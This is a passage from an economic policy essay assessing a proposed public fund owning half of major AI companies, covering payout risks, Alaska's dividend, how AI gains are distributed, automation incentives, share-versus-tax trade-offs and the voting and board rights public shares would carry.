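Shareholders would bear any losses, and under the bill the public would be the largest shareholder. Sanders's office, however, has said that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses.

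The claim is right about cash, because shareholders generally do not have to pay a failed company's debts. If share prices halved, the fund would lose $3.5 trillion on paper, but the Treasury would not have to pay anything. The bill also bars the fund from rescuing an insolvent AI company, although Congress could still fund a rescue with other money.

Avi-Yonah makes the related point that the government need not realise its losses, because it can wait for prices to recover. This works only if the government can do without the money in the meantime. To keep paying $350 billion after prices had halved, the fund would have to sell 10% of its shares a year instead of 5%, and the loss on those shares would be permanent.

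The larger risk is to the programmes Congress comes to pay for with the fund. If prices halved, spending at the 5% rate would drop by $175 billion a year, and Congress would have to cut programmes, raise taxes or borrow. Tangen (2026), who runs Norway's fund, reports in *The Finance Speech* that it already pays for 25% of the national budget, under a rule that limits spending to 3% of the fund's value. He warned that a 40% fall in that value would mean 40% less to spend. In a depression like that of the 1930s, he calculates, the yearly amount would drop from 579 billion kroner to about 290 billion. The difference equals the cost of the country's defence and all its hospitals.

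Sanders's fund would pay for much less of the American budget, since $350 billion is about 5% of federal spending. A family of four that had come to rely on $4,000 a year might still find the cut harder to absorb than the government would.

A fund of AI shares would protect people much better if AI succeeds by replacing workers than if it fails. If AI companies prosper by replacing workers, their shares should rise while wages fall, so the fund would pay more just when people needed it. This is an advantage of holding AI shares over other assets. But if investors decide that AI will never earn back what companies have spent on it, the shares could fall while data centre builders and technology companies lay people off. Tangen warns that in a long crisis, tax revenue may fall and spending on unemployment benefits may rise while the fund shrinks.

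### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents from a public fund every year since 1982. Since 1976, its constitution has required at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenue to go into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests it in a broad range of assets. Schena puts the fund at $91 billion, or about $123,000 per Alaskan. Sanders's fund would hold $20,500 per American, and a fund with 5% of OpenAI would hold $125 per American.

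The payments have varied a great deal:

| Year | Dividend per person |
|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 |
| 1984 | $331 (the lowest) |
| 2000 | $1,964 |
| 2012 | $878 |
| 2022 | $3,284 (the highest, including $662 of energy relief) |
| 2023 | $1,312 |
| 2025 | $1,000 |
| 2026 | $1,200 |

The size of Alaska's dividend depends on legislators as well as markets. If the state paid out 5% of its $91 billion fund to about 630,000 recipients, each would get around $7,200. They get $1,200 because legislators spend most of what the state now draws from the fund on public services. Sanders's bill would likewise let Congress decide how to split the money between dividends and public services.

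Economists have used Alaska's dividend to test whether people work less when the government gives them money. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2018), compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the payments began. They found no effect on the share of people with jobs, though the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. They suggest that some people cut their hours, but that recipients' spending created enough jobs to make up for it. A dividend of one or two thousand dollars a year is too small to show what people would do with a payment they could live on.

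The effect on poverty is larger. Matthew Berman, an economist at the University of Alaska, estimated in a 2024 paper that the dividend had reduced the number of Alaskans below the US poverty line by 20% to 40%. Among Indigenous people in rural Alaska, it cut the poverty rate from 28% to less than 22%. Because every child gets a full payment, a poor family with three children gains much more than a single adult. Sanders's $1,023 is about half of Alaska's average dividend after adjusting for inflation, so it would probably reduce poverty by less, and a $6 payment would have no noticeable effect.

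Alaska's record is a better guide to what people do with the money than to whether an AI fund could keep paying it. Alaska's fund keeps receiving oil revenue in cash, while an AI fund would receive most of its shares at the start. The collapse of one company could also destroy much of an AI fund's value, but would hardly affect Alaska's fund.

Alaska also spreads out the effect of a crash by basing its yearly draw on the fund's average value over five years. If prices halved and stayed low, the draw would shrink by about 10% of its original size each year for five years. Congress could copy this rule to protect households from a sudden cut. But in the first year after a crash, an AI fund without dividends would have to sell shares at half the old price, and sell 9% of them instead of 5%.

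## What changing the owners leaves unequal

Even a fund that never had to cut its payments could share only the profits of the companies it owned, and much of what AI adds to the economy goes elsewhere. When a hospital uses Claude to draft its letters, a public stake in Anthropic doesn't capture Nvidia's profit on the chips, the staff time the hospital saves or any eventual savings for patients.

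### Where the gains go

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) divides the AI industry into companies that sell hardware, companies that own data centres and rent out computing power, and companies that rent that power to run AI models. Google belongs to all three groups.

So far the hardware companies make most of the profit. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, and paid its shareholders $28.1 billion in dividends and buybacks. OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) gives its operating loss as $10.9 billion, while a later article, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026), cites a Financial Times figure of $13.5 billion.

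Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, mainly because it spent $5 billion on short-term computing, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That $5 billion was income for the companies that rented out the computers. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) reports that cloud marketplaces, which resell Claude, brought in 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and kept about 16% of those sales.

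Firms that use AI may keep part of the gain if they own something the AI laboratories lack. Peterson's example is Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed experiments, Ginkgo's automated laboratory ran them, and together they cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. Ginkgo now sells a product based on the work, and neither company has said whether OpenAI gets a royalty.

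Other firms will have to pass their savings on to customers because their rivals have the same AI. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) finds that cheaper computing can even reduce the profits of firms that build products on AI models, because they all spend more on improving quality. Customers also gain directly when AI gets cheaper. On Vercel, a platform that gives software developers access to many models, use of OpenAI's models almost doubled between June and July 2026. The value of that use at published prices grew by only about 15%, though some customers had probably switched to cheaper models.

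The remaining gains go to workers. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect higher pay for people whose work is essential and hard to automate. A worker whose job could be done entirely by AI would earn no more than the AI costs.

Nobody knows how large each group's share will be, so the amounts below are invented, for an economy in which AI adds $1,000 billion a year.

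| Who gains | Gain | Fund with half of the laboratories | Fund with half of the laboratories, chipmakers and data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI laboratories | $50bn | $25bn | $25bn |
| Chipmakers and data centre owners | $250bn | 0 | $125bn |
| Firms that use AI | $200bn | 0 | 0 |
| Customers | $400bn | 0 | 0 |
| Workers with higher pay | $100bn | 0 | 0 |
| Total | $1,000bn | $25bn | $150bn |

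Owning half of the laboratories brings the public 2.5% of the gains, and owning all of them would bring only 5%. If the laboratories raised their prices and took another $150 billion from their customers, the fund would collect $75 billion of it, but the public, as customers, would pay the full $150 billion.

Covering more companies helps much more than taking a larger stake in the laboratories. Sanders's bill covers chipmakers and data centres, and in *Lead, Own, Share*, Matrice Jacobine (2025) also proposes that public funds invest in computing infrastructure and its suppliers. To reach the firms that use AI, the public would have to own part of almost every company, as in Baker's plan for a 21% stake in all corporations. That plan would collect $105 billion here, but much of the money would not be new because the plan would also replace the corporate tax.

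The laboratories' share may grow, and investors are betting that it will. Peterson calculates that to justify their valuations from earlier this year, $852 billion for OpenAI and $965 billion for Anthropic, the two companies would need combined revenue of $733 billion a year within ten years on favourable assumptions, or $2.79 trillion on stricter ones. If the world spent $5 trillion on AI software and services in 2036, they would have to collect 15% of it in the first case and 56% in the second.

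### Why companies may automate too much

Giving the public shares in AI companies would not change other companies' reasons for replacing workers. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that firms that use AI, such as insurers or call centres, will automate more than is good even for their own shareholders. In their model, each firm saves money by laying people off, but those people were also customers, mostly of other firms.

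The paper's illustrative figures are easier to follow with a wage of $100 a day. Seven identical companies have 100 jobs each. AI can do any of the jobs for $30, which saves $70, but fitting it into the business costs extra, from almost nothing for the easiest job to $100 for the hardest. A laid-off worker makes up 30% of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, leaving them with $70 less. Workers spend half of their income on what these seven companies sell, so each layoff reduces sales by $35, split equally at $5 per company.

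A company deciding alone compares its $70 saving with its own $5 of lost sales. It automates 65 jobs, stopping when the next would cost $65 to convert. If the seven companies decided together, they would count all $35 of lost sales and stop at 35 jobs.

| | Jobs automated at each company | Change in its daily profit | Daily income of its present and former workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0 | 0 | $10,000 |
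| Companies decide together | 35 | +$613 | $7,550 |
| Each company decides alone | 65 | +$163 | $5,450 |

Workers and owners are both worse off when the companies decide separately. No company can fix this by holding back on its own. If one stopped after automating 35 jobs while the other six each automated 65, its profit would be $288 lower than if nobody had automated, because it would suffer from the others' layoffs without getting the full savings from its own.

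If each layoff removes *ℓ* of sales and there are *N* companies, the gap between the two outcomes is proportional to

*ℓ* × (1 − 1/*N*).

A monopolist would have no gap, because it would bear the whole loss of sales. The gap grows with the number of competitors, so competition makes this problem worse even though it lowers prices.

The result depends on laid-off workers having less to spend. If they found better-paid jobs, companies would automate too little instead of too much. The basic model also ignores what owners do with their profits, which they might spend on data centres, paying the people who build them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that layoffs on the necessary scale have not happened, and say that falling profits alongside mass layoffs would be the sign of the problem. Their model is a reason to watch for it, but weak evidence that it already exists.

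### What employee shares would do

If workers owned part of the companies, more of the profit would come back as sales. Suppose a law makes every company give its workers a fraction *ε* of its profit, and workers spend a fraction *λ* of their income on the sector's products. Each company would then feel more of the damage its layoffs did, as if it had fewer competitors. Proposition 3 of the paper shows that the *N* in its share of the lost sales, *ℓ*/*N*, becomes

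*N* − *λε*(*N* − 1).

With seven companies and *λ* at one half, that number falls from 7 to 5.5 if workers receive half of the profit, and to 4 if they receive all of it.

| Profit that goes to workers | Jobs automated at each company | Jobs the companies would automate together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 35 |
| Half | 63.6 | 35 |
| All | 61.3 | 35 |

If companies gave workers all their profits, that would close only an eighth of the gap. The gap would close completely only if *ε* equaled 1/*λ*, which would require companies to give workers twice what they earn in profit.

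No company would share profits voluntarily just to gain the extra sales. If a company gives its workers one more dollar, they spend *λ* of it on the sector's products, and the company receives 1/*N* of that spending. It gets back *λ*/*N* of the dollar, which is 7 cents in this example. Companies do give employees shares to recruit and keep them, a motive the model leaves out, but a company that needs fewer people has less reason to do so.

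This result does not depend on the new shareholders being workers. If the existing owners spend half their profits on the sector's products, as one of the paper's extensions allows, companies automate 61.3 jobs, the same number as when workers own everything and spend half. Changing the owners narrows the gap only if the new owners spend a larger share of the profits on those products than the old ones did.

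Equal payments to everyone raise sales by a fixed amount, so they do not change what a company gains from its next layoff. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say a tax on profits does not change it either, because a company that keeps 79% of its profit still does best at 65 jobs. But they treat the payments from that tax as a fixed sum, whereas the workers' profit share rises and falls with profits. If the government paid workers from a 50% profit tax as the money came in, the tax would have the same effect as a 50% employee stake. Either would save one or two jobs in a hundred. A public fund with a half stake in each of the seven companies would save as many if its recipients spent the money in the same way.

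In the paper, only a tax on automation closes the whole gap. With a tax of $30 per automated job, every company would stop after automating 35 jobs. The tax authority would have to find out which jobs AI had replaced, and some companies would move the work abroad. A state-owned AI company could in theory achieve the same result by charging $60 a job instead of $30, but only if no other supplier undercut it.

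### Equal payments and unequal losses

Job losses fall on particular people, while a public fund usually pays everyone the same. If five million Americans lost jobs that paid $60,000 a year, they would lose $300 billion a year in wages. Sanders's fund might pay out $350 billion a year, which would more than cover those wages. But if the money were divided equally among all Americans, each worker who lost a job would get $1,023, less than 2% of their old pay. The five million would receive about $5 billion in total, and the other $345 billion would go to everybody else.

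Aid for people who have lost their jobs does much more for them, and it also narrows the gap in the layoff model. If higher benefits let workers recover 65% of their lost pay instead of 30%, each layoff would reduce sales by $17.50 instead of $35, and the gap would fall from 30 jobs to 15. Companies would lose slightly less in sales from each layoff, so they would automate 67.5 jobs instead of 65, but the gap would still shrink because the layoffs would do less harm.

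Targeted aid requires an official to decide whether AI caused a particular layoff, and generous benefits may discourage people from retraining. A graduate who never found a first job has no lost wage to replace. These problems get worse as AI spreads, and if it eventually did most work, there would be little point in separating the displaced from everyone else. While most people still have jobs, insurance for laid-off workers is probably a better use of limited money than equal payments, which make more sense if most people are out of work.

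### When most income comes from capital

Growiec and colleagues study that second situation. In their framework, income comes from physical capital (including chips and robots), human work and AI software. Leaving out taxes and foreign owners, they measure the inequality of incomes as

*K*²*v*(capital) + *H*²*v*(work) + *A*²*v*(software) + overlap.

*K*, *H* and *A* are the fractions of total income that come from each source. Each *v* measures how unequally people receive that kind of income, as a variance relative to the average. The overlap is positive when the same people receive several kinds of income, as a well-paid engineer with a large share portfolio does.

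Universal basic capital lowers *v*(capital), because everyone gets some capital. It doesn't directly change wages, so a surgeon still earns more than a cleaner. If people could sell their holdings, many would, as Russians did with their vouchers. Growiec and colleagues warn that the policy would then stop working.

Capital is spread much less evenly than income. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, the United States scores 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for listed shares. So if income shifts from work to capital, it goes to a smaller group of people.

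A simplified example shows how much difference public ownership could make. Let *v* be 4 for capital and 0.5 for work, and ignore software and the overlap. The last column assumes that a fund takes half of everyone's capital and pays everyone an equal share of the income from it.

| Capital's share of income | Inequality with no fund | Inequality with the fund |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 0.8 |

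By halving private holdings, the fund cuts their variance, *v*(capital), to a quarter. But if capital's share rose to 90%, the public would need to own half of the country's capital just to keep inequality where it started. If capital also became more concentrated, the required public share would rise only to about 56%.

No current proposal comes close. American households have a net worth of well over $150 trillion, according to the Federal Reserve, so Sanders's $7 trillion would be less than 5% of it. Sharing that much equally would lower *v*(capital) by about a tenth. The reduction would be somewhat larger if AI shares are more concentrated than other wealth, and much larger if AI companies grew to make up most of all wealth.

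Growiec and colleagues expect capital's share of income to approach 100% if AI can do every essential task. Human work would no longer be scarce, and anyone with a spare chip could run another copy of the software. Production would depend on the number of machines, and the income would go to their owners. Software's share might rise sharply at first, but eventually it too would shrink towards zero. In that case, the public would do better in the long run holding shares in chipmakers, data centres and robots than in AI laboratories.

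Investors in the laboratories are betting instead that the laboratories' software will stay profitable for a long time. In Peterson's calculation, about three-quarters of the two companies' value comes from cash they would generate more than ten years from now. Both views could be right if the laboratories come to own much of the hardware. The laboratories might also keep prices high because they have few competitors, a possibility Growiec and colleagues leave open. A fund that held every layer of the industry would not have to guess which layer will earn the profits.

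The same framework also predicts that if people remained essential for some tasks, labour would keep a stable share of income and inequality would eventually fall back towards its earlier level.

### How much the government would have to collect

A payment that people could partly live on needs far more money than any stake in the laboratories is likely to produce. Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, calculates how productive AI would have to become before a government could afford one. His benchmark is $12,000 a year for every American adult, or about 11% of national income. The necessary productivity is proportional to

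[*b* / (*Θ*(1 − *c*))]^0.66,

where *b* is the payment as a fraction of national income, *Θ* is the fraction of AI's capital income that the government collects through taxes or ownership, and *c* is the fraction that goes on operating and complying with regulation. Nayebi sets *c* at 60% and assumes that machines can do 42% of tasks and that AI creates no new kinds of work.

| Fraction the government collects | How productive AI must be, compared with existing automation |
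|---|---|
| 9% (corporate tax in the United Arab Emirates) | 7.7 times |
| 14.5% (US corporate tax actually collected) | 5.6 times |
| 22% (business tax in Norway) | 4.2 times |
| 33% | 3.2 times |
| 100% | 1.6 times |

The last row follows from the formula. Going from 14.5% to 33% lowers the threshold by 2.4, and continuing to 100% lowers it by only another 1.6. Nayebi concludes that a government can get most of the benefit without full nationalisation. Reducing the payment to 5% of national income also lowers the US threshold, from 5.6 to about 3.3.

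These thresholds are rough, since changing only the assumed operating costs moves the US figure between 4.8 and 7.6. The first row understates what the Emirates collect, because Abu Dhabi also owns large investment funds. Singapore similarly combines a 17% corporate tax with public investments, and its government can spend up to half of their expected long-term returns.

A 33% stake in the laboratories would collect far less than 33% of AI's income. In the $1,000 billion example, all companies together earn $500 billion, and half of the laboratories' profit is 5% of this total. Added to the 14.5% that tax already takes, the 33% stake would lower the threshold from 5.6 to about 4.7. Adding half of the chipmakers and data centres would lower it to about 2.9.

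### Shares compared with taxes

A government could also leave the shares in private hands and tax the income from them. Growiec and colleagues find that a 50% tax on capital income, paid out equally, reduces income inequality as much as public ownership of half the capital would, since the formula is the same in both cases. The two policies differ in how easily owners can avoid them and in which gains they reach.

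| Method | What the public collects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Public shares | Part of the profits and of any rise in value | Companies outside the fund |
| Tax on profits | Part of the profits that companies report | Companies that report losses or move profits abroad |
| Tax on all capital income | Part of profits, interest and rent, in any industry | Capital that owners hide or move abroad |
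| Tax on AI use | A charge on each piece of text a model processes | Most hardware profits, and more of the total as software gets cheaper |

Taxes on profits and capital income cover the whole economy, including firms that use AI but would never belong to an AI fund. They also raise cash without the government having to sell assets. A tax on AI use is easy to justify while AI income is highly concentrated, and Growiec and colleagues think it could at first reduce inequality more than a tax on capital. They expect the tax on AI use to stop mattering if software's share of income shrinks. Users, including students and small businesses, would also pay part of this tax through higher prices.

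The best argument for shares is that they rise in value before a company has any profit. Anthropic was worth $965 billion after its funding round in May 2026, which made a 5% stake worth $48 billion. New investors have since put in about $117 billion, which would have diluted that stake to about 4.6%. At the November listing price, it would still have been worth $69 billion, a gain of roughly $21 billion in six months. A 21% tax on Anthropic's second-quarter operating profit would have raised about $205 million, even with no deductions, and the company made a loss in the third quarter.

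Shares are also harder than taxes to avoid by shifting profits. An American company might earn $10 billion from AI but pay $8 billion of it in royalties to a subsidiary that holds its patents in a low-tax country. Before any rules against profit shifting apply, a 21% tax on the remaining $2 billion raises $420 million instead of $2.1 billion. A fund that owns 21% of the parent company indirectly owns 21% of the subsidiary, so its 21% claim covers the full $10 billion. Nayebi notes that AI companies can also shift profits through cloud contracts and the prices that related companies charge each other.

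A yearly wealth tax could collect from rising share prices too, but officials would have to value unlisted companies such as OpenAI every year, and owners would argue for low values. A public shareholder needs no valuation until it sells. Growiec and colleagues describe another way to collect early, in which the government sells permits to build robots and computing capacity. It would receive this money before owners made any profits they could hide.

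A public fund gains nothing from profit that goes to a company it does not own. If Google charged Anthropic more for computing power, a fund that held only Anthropic would lose, whereas a tax on Google's profits would collect part of the money. Unsold shares can also fall in price, while the government keeps the tax it has already collected.

The advantage also depends on getting the shares early and for less than they are worth, so the argument supports an equity tax or a gift of shares much more than buying shares on the market.

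## Voting rights and board seats attached to public shares

Unlike a tax, shares can also carry votes. Congress could attach any amount of control to a public stake, whatever the stake's size.

### Shares without votes

Baker's plan for non-voting shares would give the government the least control. He writes in his CEPR article that nobody would "have to worry about Donald Trump running Anthropic or OpenAI". In *Just Say No to Bernie Sanders’s AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Baker says that Trump may be an aberration, but that voters have elected him twice and could choose someone like him again.

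A non-voting shareholder can block almost no company decisions. Delaware law gives it a vote only if the company wants to change its charter in a way that harms that class of shares, for example by ending its right to equal dividends. It can't nominate a director or put a proposal to other shareholders. It can read what the company publishes and, if it has a good reason, ask for a limited set of board records such as minutes, but it normally can't demand the results of a safety test.

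A fund with a 5% stake in Anthropic or OpenAI would own enough to sue if the directors ignored the company's public purpose. But judges rarely overrule directors who can show that they considered that purpose, so the threat of a suit would not change much.

Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, but they also have influence over the company because it depends on their data centres. A public fund with the same shares would not have that influence.

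### Ordinary voting shares

If the public's shares carry votes, the number of votes depends on which class of share the fund receives. Bearer-Friend and Polcz point out that copying each company's existing share classes would give the public equal stakes in different companies but not necessarily equal control over them.

Suppose a company's founders hold 20 shares with ten votes each, and outside investors hold 80 shares with one vote each. The founders own a fifth of the company but have 200 of the 280 votes, or 71%. Congress then takes half of the company by making it issue 100 new shares.

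| New shares for the fund | Fund's votes | Founders' votes | Outside investors' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 with ten votes, 80 with one vote | 50% | 36% | 14% |
| 100 with one vote | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| 100 with no vote | 0% | 71% | 29% |

The fund owns half of the company in every row, but with one-vote shares it could never outvote the founders, even if every outside investor sided with it. Sanders's bill uses the method in the first row. A law that required only "half of the shares" would let founders choose the method in the second or third row.

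A minority stake gives more influence in a company without a dominant founder. If holders of 80% of the other shares vote, a fund with 5% needs 47% of those other votes to win, and a fund with 26% needs only 28%. It is even easier to block a change that requires a two-thirds majority, as the French state did at Renault with a stake of almost 20%.

Shareholders have limited power to initiate changes. They can nominate directors and propose resolutions, but most resolutions are only advisory, and under Delaware law the board must initiate a merger or a change to the charter. A minority shareholder usually can't count on a board seat either. Each seat normally goes to the candidate with the most votes, so whoever controls most of the votes can fill every seat. At OpenAI, the foundation appoints the directors, so giving the public 5% of the company in ordinary shares would not give it a board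 seat.

Directors can see almost any document in the company, but shareholders can't. Bearer-Friend and Polcz list direct access to information as one advantage owners have over regulators, but owners get that access mostly by having a director on the board. One of their designs would provide it through a new kind of share that comes with board seats.

A government can also agree to limit how it uses its votes. The US government owns about a tenth of Intel in ordinary shares, but it took no board seat and promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

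### The golden share in U.S. Steel

A golden share lets its holder veto specified decisions, however little the share is worth. Britain kept golden shares in several companies it privatised in the 1980s, such as Rolls-Royce, mainly to prevent foreign takeovers. The US government got one in U.S. Steel in June 2025, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company for nearly $15 billion.

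Under the main terms of the government's golden share, reported by Fortune (2025), U.S. Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, change its name, close factories or transfer production or jobs abroad. A lawyer quoted by S&P Global understood that the share carries no equity, so the government would get control without any of the profit.

The veto was first tested that September over U.S. Steel's plan to stop processing steel slabs at the Illinois plant mentioned earlier, in Granite City. According to a White House statement in Transport Topics (2025), Trump never issued a formal veto because the administration's threat to use the golden share was enough.

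A veto can give its holder, and sometimes other people, bargaining power, but it cannot make a company build a furnace or raise wages. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) reports that the steelworkers' union entered contract talks this summer with protection against offshoring that it would otherwise have had to negotiate. But the veto does not stop U.S. Steel from moving jobs to non-union plants inside the United States, which was one of the union's main fears about the takeover. Labour specialists quoted in the article also said the company might be slower to agree to higher pay, because it can no longer adjust its investments freely if business worsens.

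The gap over non-union plants is another example of an incomplete contract, because whoever writes the list of vetoes has to guess which decisions will matter. A golden share in an AI company could give its holder a veto over the release of any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The holder then couldn't block the release of a smaller model that turned out to be just as dangerous, or a decision to lay off half of the people who test models.

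The government can only veto decisions it knows about, which would be a bigger problem in AI than in steel. U.S. Steel had announced its plan for Granite City, and nobody can idle a steel plant in secret. If an AI company skipped a test, outsiders might never learn of it.

U.S. Steel's golden share partly deals with this by letting the president appoint one director. Two months after the Granite City dispute, Trump's *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025) appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to the board and gave William Kimmitt, an under secretary in the same department, the power to use the vetoes. AIST's *U. S. Steel Announces its Board of Directors* (2025) lists seven directors that July, so Shapiro would be one of eight if nobody had left. The others can outvote him, but he can read the board's papers. The companies had said the seat was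 for an independent director, but Shapiro keeps it only while he works for the government, and Trump can replace him sooner.

The veto is unusually personal. Spotlight PA (2025) quotes the company's charter, which requires the written consent of "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee" while he is president. Under any other president, the Treasury and Commerce departments would hold the veto. The White House said that the share was "not granted to Trump specifically, but to whoever the president is", but the charter's wording contradicts this. The holder of this share can stop a listed decision alone, while a fund with 26% of the votes would have to persuade other shareholders.

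### Half the votes under the Senate bill

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders proposes giving the government voting shares and "equal representation" on each company's board. The government would use both to block harmful decisions and push for helpful ones.

The bill's text could give the fund more than half the board seats, because the U.S. Senate version directs the commission that runs the fund to elect "the largest number" of directors its shares allow. Only votes cast count in an election. In the example above, the fund has 280 of 560 votes. If outside investors holding 16 votes did not take part, the fund would have 280 of 544, or 51.5%, and could fill every seat that shareholders elect. If everyone voted and all the private holders opposed the fund, the result would be a tie and the sitting directors would normally stay.

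The result at Anthropic is harder to predict. The company would have to issue a second Class F share to match the founders' share. If the two shares split the founders' 50.1% of the general vote, the fund would end up with half of the general vote, but that vote fills only three of the seven board seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 through a special class of stock, and if that is still so, the fund would get half of that class too. The fund and the trust could then deadlock over who should fill the four seats.

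The directors the fund appoints would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when doing so conflicted with the financial interests of the company or its other shareholders. This reverses the usual rule that a director serves the company and all its shareholders, whoever appointed her.

**Protection from lawsuits.** If the board delayed a new model for six months of safety tests, at a cost of $10 billion, private shareholders would bear half the cost but could not sue the directors for putting public safety first. The protection covers any action the board takes to advance the goals, so it also helps private directors who vote with the fund's directors. Shareholders could still sue a director for self-dealing if he steered a contract to his own company.

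The bill does not rank the five goals, and almost any decision serves at least one of them. A director could promote worker welfare by voting to keep unneeded staff, or financial solvency by voting to fire them, so neither vote would carry much legal risk. The bill also gives citizens no right to sue, so a representative who chose badly on their behalf would answer only to the commission.

The commission would have to publish its shareholder votes every quarter, but boards and managers make most of a company's important decisions. The bill also requires an annual report on what each "commissioner serving on the board" of an AI company has done there. Another clause bars anyone on such a board from being a commissioner, so if the bill is read literally, the report would cover nobody. Congress could fix this by changing "commissioner" to "representative".

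### When a board splits evenly

Suppose a board has five directors from the fund and five from private shareholders. A proposal needs a majority to pass, so either side can block one by voting together, but needs at least one vote from the other side to pass one.

The outcome then depends on what happens if the board does nothing. If the chief executive needs the board's approval to release a model, the fund's directors can block the release with five votes. If she doesn't need approval, they have to pass a motion to stop her, which takes more than five votes, as does dismissing her. The company's rules on which decisions need board approval would therefore matter as much as the number of seats, and the bill does not set those rules.

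It also doesn't include a way to break a tie. Under Delaware law, a court can appoint an outsider to run a company if a board deadlock threatens the company with irreparable harm and the shareholders can't resolve it. In 2015 a Delaware judge ordered the sale of TransPerfect, a profitable translation company, because its two co-founders could not agree. If an AI company's board deadlocked, a judge could end up choosing who decides whether a powerful model is safe to release.

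Under a German law from 1976, workers fill half of the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 employees. If the board is tied, the chair, whom the shareholders' side can choose, has a second vote, so shareholders win if they stay united. Congress could copy this tie-breaker, but whichever side got the second vote would control the company.

Ties might be rarer than one would expect from the numbers. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* warns that private directors might change their votes for fear of government retribution. The think tank gives no example, but the fear would be reasonable at a company that sells to the government and needs its permits.

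### How much control the public should have

In 2025 Bearer-Friend and Polcz did not want the government to gain control. They favoured a tax rate high enough to give the public an adequate voice and compensate people, but low enough not to drive away too much investment. A year later they supported Sanders's bill, which included a 50% rate and board seats. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they predict that a private deal between Trump and the companies would probably bring only non-voting stakes or a contractual share of revenue. They add that this administration or the next could unwind such a deal without asking the public.

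They are also too optimistic in arguing that a fund with half of a company could regularly sell shares without losing influence. A fund that sold 5% of its shares a year would fall below half of the votes in the first year, and its stake would keep shrinking. A quarter of the votes would still give it a lot of influence in a widely held company, but little in one where the founders had kept most of the votes.

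Avi-Yonah thinks the main reason for a government to take shares in companies is to regulate them, and criticises the 2025 proposal for offering just "limited governance rights". He would give the government a golden share, which carries a veto, in each leading AI company. He notes that the government agreed in May 2026 to take stakes totalling $2 billion in nine quantum computing companies, and argues that AI is at least as important to national security as quantum computing. He also warns that voters may blame a government that owns shares for harm it failed to prevent. That risk would be greatest under his design, because a government with a veto could not claim that it had no power to prevent the harm.

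Baker's proposal and Avi-Yonah's could work together, since non-voting shares would bring in the money and a golden share would let the government block a few dangerous decisions. Baker would presumably object, because U.S. Steel's golden share gives Trump the kind of personal power Baker fears. A simpler alternative is for Congress to list the decisions that need the government's consent in a law that applies to every AI company, including those in which the government has no share. A golden share is quicker to arrange, though, at least when a company needs the government's approval for something else, as Nippon Steel did.

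The best argument for a public director is that a law can't list everything worth knowing about a company. One public director with no veto could see test results and ask questions before a release, and would be much less likely to deadlock the board than five public directors. But a director normally has to keep the company's secrets, so Congress would need to say what the public director could report and to whom.

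### One owner on every board

Even one public director per company could weaken competition if all of these directors answered to the same fund. An owner of several competing companies loses money when they undercut one another, so it may prefer them to compete less. It can encourage this by supporting managers who avoid price wars, without ordering the companies to raise prices.

Cournot's model gives an idea of how much this could matter. If managers count each dollar of a rival's profit as *k* dollars of their own, each company produces

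(*a* − *c*) / (*b* × (*N* + 1 + *k*(*N* − 1))).

With four companies and the same costs and demand as before, the price is $3.60 when *k* is zero. It rises to $5.08 when *k* is one half and to $6.00, the monopoly price, when *k* is one. A fund that owned half of each company would gain from the higher price, but at *k* = ½ customers would lose more than three times as much as the fund gained. The public would therefore lose overall unless it bought very little AI.

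Economists disagree about whether common ownership raises prices. The best-known evidence is *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), a study of American airlines by José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu. The same large asset managers owned shares in several airlines, and the overlap varied by route and over time. Fares rose on routes where the overlap grew. The study estimated that fares on the average route were roughly 3% to 7% higher than they would have been with separate owners. It also used BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a rival asset manager, which changed who owned the airlines for reasons unrelated to ticket prices.

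The airline study's measure of common ownership combines who owns the airlines with each airline's share of passengers on a route. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the data in 2022 and found that the link with fares came from the passenger shares, not from ownership. Passenger shares can move with fares for many other reasons. The original result also depended on how much control the study assumed shareholders had while an airline was bankrupt. In a separate study of breakfast cereal, Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson found that prices were closer to what would be expected if companies ignored their rivals' profits than if they took them into account.

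These studies concern asset managers that usually hold less than a tenth of a company and have no seats on its board. If such investors don't raise prices, that is only weak evidence that a fund with half the votes and seats on every board wouldn't. But Sanders's fund would have a legal duty to promote fair competition, which BlackRock does not have.

AI companies already have some owners in common. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia all hold shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, though none of them can elect Anthropic's directors or appoint OpenAI's.

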